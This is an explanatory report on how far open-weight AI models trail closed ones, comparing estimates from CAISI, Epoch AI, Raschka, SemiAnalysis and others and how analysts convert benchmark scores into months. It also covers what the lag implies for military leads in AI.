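# How Far Open-Weight AI Models Trail Closed Ones, and What the Lag Says About Military Leads in AI

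## What the lag is and why it is used to judge military leads

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on machines its developer controls, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's interface, if at all. As of late 2026, most of the best open-weight models come from China and most of the best closed ones from the United States. The open-weight models reach a given level of capability some months after the closed ones, and this delay, which several groups measure, is called the lag. Because armed forces now build some of their systems on commercial AI models, writers on defense use the lag to gauge how long one state could stay ahead of another.

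In July 2026 the lag appeared to shrink to almost nothing. On July 16 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI unveiled a model named Kimi K3. The company Arena ranks models by asking people to choose between answers without knowing which model wrote them. In its test of front-end coding (writing the parts of a website that users see), developers preferred K3 to every leading American model, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). A day later, Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* that America's commanding lead was gone. Until then, AI executives and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. In April the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, had estimated that the newest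 model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, was about eight months behind.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came sooner than some American AI executives had expected. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model so close to the best American ones for at least another six months, and Elon Musk had suggested early 2027, according to Gordon (2026) in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that American developers train on, lost almost $600 billion in market value. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said, "This is how you lose the AI race," according to *China's Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3, Closing AI Gap with US Rivals* (ANI, 2026). Demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions within three days, according to Scientific American's *China's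 open AI strategy is changing the race*.

Estimates of the American lead soon diverged. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) wrote that it had shrunk from three years or more in 2022, by some experts' estimates, to months, and now "seemingly" to weeks. His newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, one of the Chinese developers concerned. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) said the lead had fallen from up to five years to a few months. In Froman and McGuire's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, an interview published on July 31 by the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the American think tank, said that the United States still led and that China was managing to stay six to eight months behind. He cited a joint American and British government test that had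 put K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

These people were partly measuring different things. Votes on web design are a poor guide to a model's hacking ability, and neither directly measures a country's standing in AI. The first reports also came before July 27, when Moonshot published K3's weights and outsiders could run the model themselves. Axios had warned on the first day that early benchmarks might overstate the model's reliability.

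### Models, benchmarks and compute

A language model is a program that uses a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. During training, software sets the weights by comparing the model's output with the output its developers want, adjusting the weights to shrink the difference, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Once training ends, the weights are the valuable part, because anyone with the file that contains them can run the model without having seen the training data or paid for the training.

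Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further on their own data, which engineers call fine-tuning. Froman and McGuire note that it is relatively easy to remove the safeguards that stop a model from doing dangerous things. Running the model still requires suitable hardware. K3 is too large for an ordinary laptop or desktop and needs specialized chips in a data center.

Closed models leave the developer and its government with more control. Gordon reports that in June 2026 US officials briefly cut some foreign users off from Anthropic's strongest models. Nobody can do the same to a copy of K3 on a server in another country. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* describes a range of openness, from publishing basic technical information about a model to releasing it whole. For measuring the lag, a model counts as open if its weights are available to download.

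The main developers of closed models are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). The main open-weight developers, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, are all Chinese, as is Meituan, a food-delivery company that has also trained a large model. However, the American company Meta released the weights of its Llama models, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that Chinese developers seem to be moving toward keeping their best models closed.

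Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark can be narrow. For example, the research group Epoch AI, whose page *Open-weight models* collects its work on the lag, tests visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photographs of IKEA furniture at various stages of assembly. Because a single test of this sort measures little of a model's overall capability, Epoch AI also combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The frontier is the highest capability that any model of a given kind has reached by a given date, so closed, open-weight, American and Chinese models each have their own frontier.

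Another way to compare developers is by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, which is why the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. A developer can save some compute through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling its models on an industrial scale.

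### Lag, exclusive period and durability

The lag is the time between a leading model reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the research firm SemiAnalysis judged that the open-weight model DeepSeek V3 matched it in December 2024, a lag of about seven months. The score gap is the difference between the leader's and follower's scores on the same day. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average lag of four months and an average score gap of eight ECI points.

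The exclusive period is the time during which only the leader has a given capability. It is often close to the lag but can differ from it, because published lags usually run from one public release to another, while a developer has a model before releasing it and may never release it widely. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. The exclusive period had begun for Anthropic and those partners, although the public could not download or buy the model.

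Durability is how long a state stays ahead, whether by keeping one advantage or by renewing it. A lead can therefore be durable even when the exclusive period for each advantage is short. If a leader produces a new model every six months, each able to do something its predecessor could not, and a follower matches each model exactly six months later, the leader holds each advantage for only six months but stays ahead as long as this pattern continues.

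| Date | Leader's newest capability | Follower's newest capability | What only the leader has |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | A | none | A |
| July, year 1 | B | A | B |
| January, year 2 | C | B | C |
| July, year 2 | D | C | D |

No capability stays exclusive for more than six months, but on every date in the table the leader can do something the follower cannot. If this pattern holds for ten years, so does the lead. The pattern is easily broken, however. If the leader produces nothing after C, the follower catches up in July of year 2. If instead the follower cuts its lag to three months while the leader still needs six months for each new model, the two are level half the time.

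The market for AI models has roughly followed the pattern in the table. According to SemiAnalysis, an open-weight model, Mixtral-8x7B, seemed to be closing on OpenAI's GPT-4 in December 2023, and OpenAI then moved ahead again with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, says they are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new, more valuable tasks possible. Axios reported that K3 had caught up with models that defined the American frontier only weeks before, which would mean that some exclusive periods had ended early. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building successors that could restore some of their lead.

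### The argument from a short lag to a short military lead

Militaries already use large language models in their operations. In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security describes how American forces used AI to prioritize targets and plan strikes in the war with Iran in early 2026. Anthropic reports that China's armed forces have used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles. Scharre expects China's military to have models with the same capabilities as the American ones within a few months, and every other military and armed group to have them eventually. He argues that the United States will not have the advantage in AI and drones that it once had in stealth and precision-guided weapons.

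If armies build on the same commercial models that the benchmarks compare, the lag between models may suggest a similar lag between armies. Dotterrer (2026), a US Army captain, takes this reasoning furthest in *You Can't Stockpile AI*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for generations, but only nine countries have built a bomb, because enriched uranium and precision equipment are scarce and governments can deny them to others. He argues that AI research is mostly public and that chips are much harder to keep from a rival than fissile material. He cites a three-month lag for open-weight models and rejects the assumption that American breakthroughs bring "durable, exclusive military advantage".

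None of these writers sets out every step. Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only some months.
2. That figure also holds for capabilities that matter in war.
3. Any rival state is at most that far behind.
4. A rival can put a model into military use about as fast as the leader can.
5. A lead of some months is too short to give a lasting edge.

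Therefore no state can hold an AI-based military edge for long.

Benchmarks directly measure only the first premise, and even there the answer depends on which tests one picks and how one converts scores into months. The other premises apply the figure to settings where nobody has measured the lag. Benchmark questions tend to be clean and self-contained, whereas a military system has to cope with incomplete data, deception and broken communications, according to Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official who spoke to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. A model that is three months behind at programming could be much further behind under those conditions, or not behind at all.

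The lag between open and closed models is used to judge military leads between countries because anyone can download open weights. A government with no AI industry can get K3 as soon as anyone else, so the best open-weight models seem to set a minimum for what every country has. But a government needs enough chips to run the model at the scale a war would demand. The published lag also compares only public models, and either side may be holding back something better. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that, because China operates models it has not made public, the real gap could be smaller or larger than the comparisons suggest.

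A military lead also depends on fielding time, the time an armed force takes to turn an available model into a capability in use. Suppose a rival gets a model six months after the leader. If both need a year to field it, the leader has it in service six months earlier. If the leader needs two years and the rival needs one, the rival has it in service six months earlier. Estimates of fielding time vary widely. Anthropic writes that a regime controlling a model with a new capability in, say, autonomous targeting could field it "in weeks, not years". The Cipher Brief argues that armed forces need years to absorb AI, so a lead of a few months is effectively meaningless.

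In the last premise, durability can differ from the exclusive period, because a leader may be able to replace each advantage as it expires. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, bases a policy proposal on this possibility. He writes that American developers release a new frontier model every four to six months. If the Pentagon got each one before its public release, the United States would already be launching the next model by the time a rival had copied and deployed the last. Dotterrer also thinks a form of superiority is possible, if it comes from fielding new models faster than the enemy rather than from owning secrets. Scharre expects at best a small lead in a constant race. Anthropic also sees a contest with no end point, but believes tighter controls on chips and distillation could extend the American lead to 12 to 24 months, which it thinks would be enormously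 valuable.

The following sections test these premises, starting with how analysts turn benchmark scores into a number of months.

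## How a lag in months is calculated

To calculate a lag, an analyst scores many models on one scale and finds the best open-weight model and the best closed model on each date. On a chart of capability over time, each group's best score rises in a step whenever a new model beats the group's record. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines, in days or months, and the score gap is the vertical distance, in points. Analysts do this in different ways, and some of the differences change the lag by several months.

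### Putting models on one scale

CAISI borrowed its method from educational testing. Item response theory (IRT) estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, from a record of which questions each test-taker answered correctly. It can therefore compare students who sat different exams, or AI models that were not all run on the same benchmarks.

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave each model a capability level, θ, and each task a difficulty level, δ. The probability p that the model solves the task is

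p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

An AI model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty (δ) equals its capability (θ), and its chance rises toward 100% as tasks get easier. Statisticians call this a one-parameter model because tasks differ only in difficulty. Software searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, which here came from 35 AI models and 16 benchmarks.

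The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds of solving a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the ratio depends only on the difference between their capabilities. CAISI's charts rescale θ so that 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

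On this scale OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, a difference of 460 points. Since 460/400 is 1.15, and 10 to the power of 1.15 is about 14, GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds on any given task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's are then 14 to 1, so it solves the task about 93% of the time. The same 460 points mean something different on easier and harder tasks:

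| V4 Pro's chance of solving the task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true ratio probably lies between 11 and 18.

Real benchmark results don't fit the formula this neatly. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, GPT-5.5 averaged 79% and V4 Pro 46%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were a little over four times as high. That ratio is smaller than the formula predicts, partly because the benchmark mixes tasks that both models find easy with tasks that both find very hard, which makes the averages differ by less than the results on a task in between. But the two models also tied at 96% on problems from a Princeton math contest, where the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 would solve nearly everything. A single capability number cannot capture a model that is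 strong in mathematics and weaker elsewhere.

The calculated lag depends on the mix of tests. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. Otherwise the benchmarks with the most problems would dominate. SWE-Bench Verified, a software test, has 489 problems, while one of the math tests has 30. Equal weighting is still a judgment about what matters. V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics but fell far behind in cyber and abstract reasoning, so an index with more mathematics would probably have shown a smaller score gap. CAISI's later results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 leave out abstract reasoning, so they may not be strictly comparable with those for V4 Pro.

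IRT can also place a model on the scale from very little data. In a joint test of Kimi K3's hacking ability, the British and American government testing bodies had to estimate its overall cyber score from one benchmark of 41 tasks, and the estimate had a wider margin of error than the other models' scores (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, uses a similar formula with one more parameter. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. In Epoch AI's comparison of two equally difficult benchmarks, a model that goes from 145 to 150 ECI points raises its expected score from 49% to 59% on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2.

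The odds ratio for a given ECI gap therefore depends on the benchmark. With these slopes, an 8-point gap multiplies the odds by about five on ARC-AGI and by about two on WeirdML. Epoch AI chose the scale arbitrarily, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* reports that when the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, which the evaluator METR measures as the length of task that a model can complete about half the time.

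Scores also change later, because Epoch AI recalculates all models' scores together whenever new results come in. In the data behind its May 2026 estimate, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 7.8 points above Kimi K2.6, then the best open-weight model. In the September 1 data, the gap was 10.7 points.

### From scores to months

Once every model has a score, the analyst keeps only those that set a record. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) tracks 324 open-weight models, of which only 23 scored higher than every earlier open-weight model. If one model's score is too high, it hides the real records that follow it. The scores come from a version of the Intelligence Index, made by the testing company Artificial Analysis, that consists of hard, recent benchmarks. Models from 2023 and early 2024 score so low on it that their order is partly noise. One small model, Solar Mini, scored higher than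 open-weight models that were actually stronger at the time, and yaroslavvb removed it by hand.

The lag is the time between the date a closed model first reached a given score and the date an open model matched it. Epoch AI puts Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, 2026, at 157.3 ECI points. The first closed model to reach that level was GPT-5.4 Pro, with 158.6 points, on March 5. By this measure, K3 was 133 days behind at release. The best closed model that day, Claude Fable 5, had 162.5 points, about 5.2 more than K3.

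The two measures are connected by the speed at which the frontier moves:

score gap ≈ frontier's pace × lag.

Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. At that pace, 133 days of progress is 5.1 points, almost exactly K3's gap. The formula is only approximate because the frontier moves in jumps, and a large new closed model can widen the score gap on the day it is released.

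When progress speeds up, a constant lag in months means a growing score gap. Among non-reasoning models, the ECI frontier rose by only 6 points a year. A follower four months behind would have trailed by 2 points at that pace and would trail by 4.7 points at the current one. Whether this follower is keeping up therefore depends on whether the gap is measured in months or points. Conversely, if a follower keeps the score gap constant while the frontier accelerates, its lag in months shrinks.

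CAISI calculated its eight-month figure for V4 Pro in the same way, but compared American models with Chinese ones instead of closed models with open-weight ones. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. The 460 points between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 are therefore about what American developers gained between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI also draws a straight trend line through each country's record-setting models. It later said the trends start from the release of OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to support reasoning. The horizontal distance between the lines gives a typical lag that depends less on any one model's release date.

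Using a different scale can change the result far more than any of these refinements. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb finds that V4 Pro matches Claude Sonnet 4.6 and is only 2.2 months behind. CAISI, whose tests include some that developers cannot see in advance, finds a much longer lag.

### Epoch AI's catch-up rule

Capability scores are estimates, so it is not always clear whether one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI accounted for this in its May 2026 study. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the available open-weight model with the highest ECI score and found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. Each day's lag was the number of days since that date, and the published figure was the average of these daily lags.

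Epoch AI decided what counts as significantly better using a bootstrap, a standard way of measuring how much an estimate depends on the particular data behind it. A computer draws a new dataset at random from the existing benchmark scores, so that some scores appear several times and others not at all, and fits the whole index again. It does this many times, and the spread of the resulting capability estimates shows how uncertain they are.

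Epoch AI compared the open-weight model with each earlier record-holder within the same sample, which is why the samples are called "paired." If a sample contained many results from one benchmark, that affected both models' estimates. The open-weight model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples, so it was treated as level with the older model unless the data showed fairly clearly that it was worse.

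With this rule, the average lag was four months. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to exceed the closed model's, the lag on the same data rose to six months.

Kimi K2.6 shows how the 5% rule can shorten a lag. Moonshot released it on April 20, 2026, and Epoch AI's May data gave it 151.6 points, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. Gemini 3 Pro, which set the frontier on November 18, 2025, had 153.5 points and a similarly wide interval. By the central estimates, K2.6 had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, so its lag runs from November 18 and comes to 153 days. Under the 5% rule, K2.6 counts as level if it beats Gemini 3 Pro in at least one sample in twenty, which is quite possible with intervals that wide. Its lag would then run from December 11, when GPT-5.2 Pro set the next record, and come to 130 days. If K2.6 also counted as level with GPT-5.2 Pro,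 the lag would be shorter still.

The 5% rule therefore favors the follower, especially when the data are poor. If few people have tested a new open-weight model, its estimate is very uncertain, so it beats slightly better models in more of the samples and its lag shrinks without any evidence that it is better. Comparing central estimates has a different weakness, because a model that scores a tenth of a point below an older one doesn't count as having matched it, and that small gap can add weeks to its lag.

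Epoch AI's average score gap of 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11) is calculated without any such allowance for the follower, by subtracting one central estimate from the other. It is therefore too large to fit the four-month lag. At 14 points a year, a four-month lag corresponds to a gap of about 4.7 points, and a six-month lag to 7. Six months fits the 8-point gap better, and is the better estimate of how much earlier closed models had typically reached the level of the best open-weight ones. The four-month figure is closer to the shortest lag that the data leave plausible.

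### Choosing the dates

Developers of open-weight models often offer a new model through their own programming interface (API) before they publish the weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 and published its weights 11 days later. The model's lag on the ECI is 133 days counted to the release, and would be 144 counted to the publication of the weights. The release date is better for judging how far Moonshot's engineers were behind their American competitors. But anyone who wants to run the model out of its developer's reach, as an armed force might, has to wait for the weights.

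*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of each major open-weight model as the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or exceeded its score and the day its weights became public. Raschka took the scores from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index because he wanted a common scale for the whole period from May 2024 to December 2026, and the company's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests from one version to the next. By this method, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. The lag would have been 84 days if he had used the date Moonshot first offered the model.

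The lag also grows after an open-weight model is released. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. On December 3, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, even if closed developers release nothing. The score gap, by contrast, grows only when a closed model sets a new record.

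Both numbers are correct. Moonshot took 64 days to catch up, and on December 3 someone limited to open weights was 93 days behind. The lag averaged about 79 days over those 29 days. Epoch AI's daily average includes the waits between releases, whereas a list of release-day lags leaves them out and so tends to make the lag look shorter.

Analysts can also measure a lag without a common scale. On a single benchmark, they can set a threshold at every five percentage points and measure the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. They can then average the lags from many benchmarks. This works only if the people running each benchmark tested all the leading models, since a missing open-weight model can make the lag look longer than it was, and a missing closed one can make it look shorter. Luck also affects the results, because the first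 model to cross a threshold is often one that happened to score above its usual level, and a group with more models in the test has more chances of that.

Such a measurement spans months, so the analyst has to decide which date it describes. Raschka puts DeepSeek's R1, released on January 20, 2025, 130 days behind OpenAI's o1-preview, released on September 12, 2024. If the analyst assigns the 130 days to January, they are a backward-looking gap, the age of the closed models that the best open-weight model has just matched. Assigning them to September gives a forward-looking gap, which is how long open-weight models took to match what was then the best closed model.

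The estimates from CAISI, Epoch AI, Raschka and yaroslavvb are all backward-looking, because an analyst can calculate that kind of gap on the day an open-weight model comes out. A forward-looking gap does not exist yet for the newest closed models, because no open-weight model has matched them. Leaving those models out would bias the result, since the only recent gaps in the data would be ones that followers had closed quickly, and the lag would seem to be shrinking even if it was not.

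For judging a military lead, however, the forward-looking gap is often more useful, because it is about as long as the leader will be the only one with its newest capability. It matches the backward-looking gap only if followers keep catching up at the same speed. On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the Progress Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Raschka could calculate that closed models had reached 337 about 93 days earlier, but nobody yet knew how long open-weight models would take to reach 368.

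## Estimates from general benchmarks, 2024 to December 2026

In November 2024, TIME reported on a study in which Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year. Epoch AI had compared the benchmark scores and training compute of hundreds of notable models going back to 2018. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out.

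Epoch AI's later estimates are much lower. In October 2025, it reported that the lag had averaged three months since January 2023, with an average score gap of 7 ECI points. For the first five months of 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points. The October average covers much of the period in which the older study found a one-year lag, so part of the drop comes from a change of method.

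CAISI (2025) evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it to be the most capable Chinese model to date, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI did not estimate a lag in months, and the scores suggest this would have been hard because the lag differed so much between tests. K2 Thinking solved 56% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified, against 67% for Claude Opus 4, a model more than five months older, which puts it more than five months behind on that test. It showed no lag on problems from a Stanford math contest, where it solved 93%, compared with 82% for Opus 4 and 92% for GPT-5.

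CAISI did report a lag in its next two evaluations, of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and about six months for GLM-5.2. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI found that it performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025.

Other analysts have worked from published scores. *How far behind are open models?*, by the team that runs the WeirdML test of machine-learning programming, collects results from 17 benchmarks. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) uses 18 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag fitted to METR's measurements of how long a task each model can complete.

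| Published | Source | Models and tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | TIME, on Epoch AI's study | Best open models of 2024; benchmarks and training compute | About 12 months |
| Oct 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2023; ECI | 3.5 months, rounded to 3 |
| Dec 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking; 8 benchmarks | No figure in months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro; 9 benchmarks | About 8 months |
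| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026; ECI | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2; Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| June 2026 | Dborin | Best open-weight models; average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months |
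| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2; 9 benchmarks | About 6 months |
| Aug 2026 | SemiAnalysis | Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2; 4 benchmarks of agentic work | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Sept 2026 | Mozilla | METR's task lengths | About 4.4 months |
| Dec 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro; Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |

All the estimates of the lag from 2025 and 2026 are between two and ten months, and most are between three and six. The highest estimates come from tests that developers could not fully see in advance. CAISI's figures also compare Chinese models with American ones, which is slightly different from comparing open models with closed ones.

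Raschka describes the major open-weight releases since 2024 as roughly two to six months behind at launch. The six-month figure comes from Amazon's Ergo, which was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1, 2026. Ergo was the best American open-weight model, but the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro already scored higher. The other releases he names (Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro) were two to four months (64 to 130 days) behind.

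### One model, several lags

Much of the spread in the table remains even when analysts pick the same model. Llama 3.1 405B was 16 months behind in Epoch AI's 2024 study and 71 days behind in Raschka's series. In its October 2025 data, Epoch AI rated the model on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of the time, released a month earlier. By that measure, open-weight models then had no lag until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

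The estimates differ so much because the closed frontier had barely moved. On the ECI, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 15 months later, so each point represented almost four months of progress. A slightly higher score could therefore move a model from more than a year behind to nearly up to date. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, while Llama 3.1, released some two months later, scored 128 and counted as level with the best model in the world. SemiAnalysis attributes the plateau to OpenAI's decision to use GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter.

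By 2026 the frontier was moving much faster, but estimates of a single model's lag still varied. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in Raschka's series and 133 days behind on the ECI. The blogger thezvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that it was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the four agentic benchmarks that SemiAnalysis combined, so it had no lag by that measure, although the firm's staff still preferred Fable for their daily work.

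K3's results varied enough between benchmarks to support almost any of these figures. Moonshot published scores on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Depending on which four or five of those tests an analyst picked, K3 could have come out ahead of every American model or clearly behind the best.

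On public tests, the best open-weight models of 2026 trail closed ones by roughly four to six months. Estimates outside that range usually reflect a particular choice of tests or of the rule for matching open models to closed ones. The estimate for a single model can easily be off by two months in either direction.

### Is the lag shrinking?

Epoch AI describes the lag of early 2026 as slightly larger than its earlier average, but the evidence that it grew is weak. The October 2025 estimate has a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes the later figure of four months. Epoch AI also averaged over levels of capability in 2025 but over days in 2026. And it warned in October that the lag then probably looked larger than it was, because newer open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b didn't yet have enough test results for a score.

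CAISI's trend lines suggest a steady lag. In its evaluation of V4 Pro, CAISI wrote that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months. Two months later it put GLM-5.2 six months behind, but most of the apparent gain may come from a change of tests. CAISI had dropped abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas, from the second evaluation. On the seven benchmarks outside cyber that CAISI ran on both models, their scores were almost the same, and chance could easily explain each difference. GLM-5.2 scored two points lower on PortBench, CAISI's private software test, though it did score higher in cyber.

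Estimates differ most clearly on the lag around New Year 2025. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb finds that the lag reached a record 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 only matched Claude 3 Opus, and has since narrowed to between 2 and 3.5 months. *How far behind are open models?* reports that the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since, on both public and private benchmarks. The public and private sets share no tests, so the pattern is less likely to be a quirk of a few benchmarks.

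DeepSeek released V3 and R1 less than four weeks apart, but a trend line for the lag is likely to slope down if it starts with V3 and up if it starts with R1. V3 was not a reasoning model, and the Intelligence Index consists of hard, recent tests on which reasoning models have a large advantage. On the simpler tests of V3's time, such as word problems and short programming exercises, SemiAnalysis found that V3 scored 94.1 points, almost level with GPT-4o's 95.5. R1 was a reasoning model, and on several benchmarks it reached levels that OpenAI's o1-preview had first reached only four months before.

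Individual releases can also disappoint. In 2024 TIME wrote that Llama 4 might shrink the gap further if Meta released it openly. Meta did so in April 2025, but according to SemiAnalysis, the model ended the optimism that R1 had created.

SemiAnalysis makes the strongest claim that open-weight models are catching up faster. It divides the history of language models into three eras and uses different benchmarks for each, because a benchmark stops being informative once every good model scores near the top. At the start of an era, one closed developer takes the lead with a new method. Others then work out the method, copy it and close the gap. SemiAnalysis finds that the time open-weight models need to match the first closed model has halved with each era.

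The closed developers were speeding up too. SemiAnalysis also reports how often they released new models in each era, and dividing one figure by the other shows how many closed releases fit into the time it took to catch up:

| Era | Closed model to match | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken | Average time between closed releases | Closed releases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
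| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |

(The 17 months run from March 2023, when OpenAI began selling developers access to GPT-3.5 Turbo.) The time taken fell by almost three quarters in months but hardly changed in closed releases. By the time an open-weight model matched the era's first closed model, closed developers had typically released two or three more. A new model in 2026 may be a smaller step than one in 2023, in which case counting releases would overstate the lag. Still, the comparison fits thezvi's comment about K3 that the lag was fewer months than before "but the months are denser now."

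The halving depends on a few choices, including when R1 is counted as having caught up with o1-preview. SemiAnalysis judged that R1 was 12.1 points short in January 2025 and that only the updated version in May caught up, which gives a lag of 8.5 months. Raschka treats the original R1 as level with o1-preview, which gives 4.3 months. With that figure, the successive lags would be 17, 4.3 and 4.8 months, so the lag would have dropped sharply once and then stopped shrinking. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* gives some support to SemiAnalysis's stricter view, because it reports that R1 did not fully catch up on WeirdML either.

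The start of the agentic era is also debatable. SemiAnalysis starts it with Claude Opus 4.5, which most experts regard as the first reliable agent, although GPT-5.2 did better on the same benchmarks. GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model in the comparison to beat GPT-5.2, six months later. With GPT-5.2 as the starting point, the lag would fall from 8.5 months to 6 in the last step, a much slower decline.

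Together, the estimates clearly indicate that no lag since 2024 has been as long as the 14 to 16 months open-weight developers took to match GPT-4. It is much less certain whether the lag has shrunk since early 2025. Artificial Analysis's composite indexes suggest that it has, the 17-benchmark study suggests the opposite, and Epoch AI's averages are too imprecise to show which is right.

### The forecast of a zero gap on December 3, 2026

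In June 2026 a chart circulated on Twitter showing how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. Dborin, the founder of the AI company Doubleword, drew a straight line through the data and, in a partly joking forecast, projected that the lag would reach zero around December 3, 2026.

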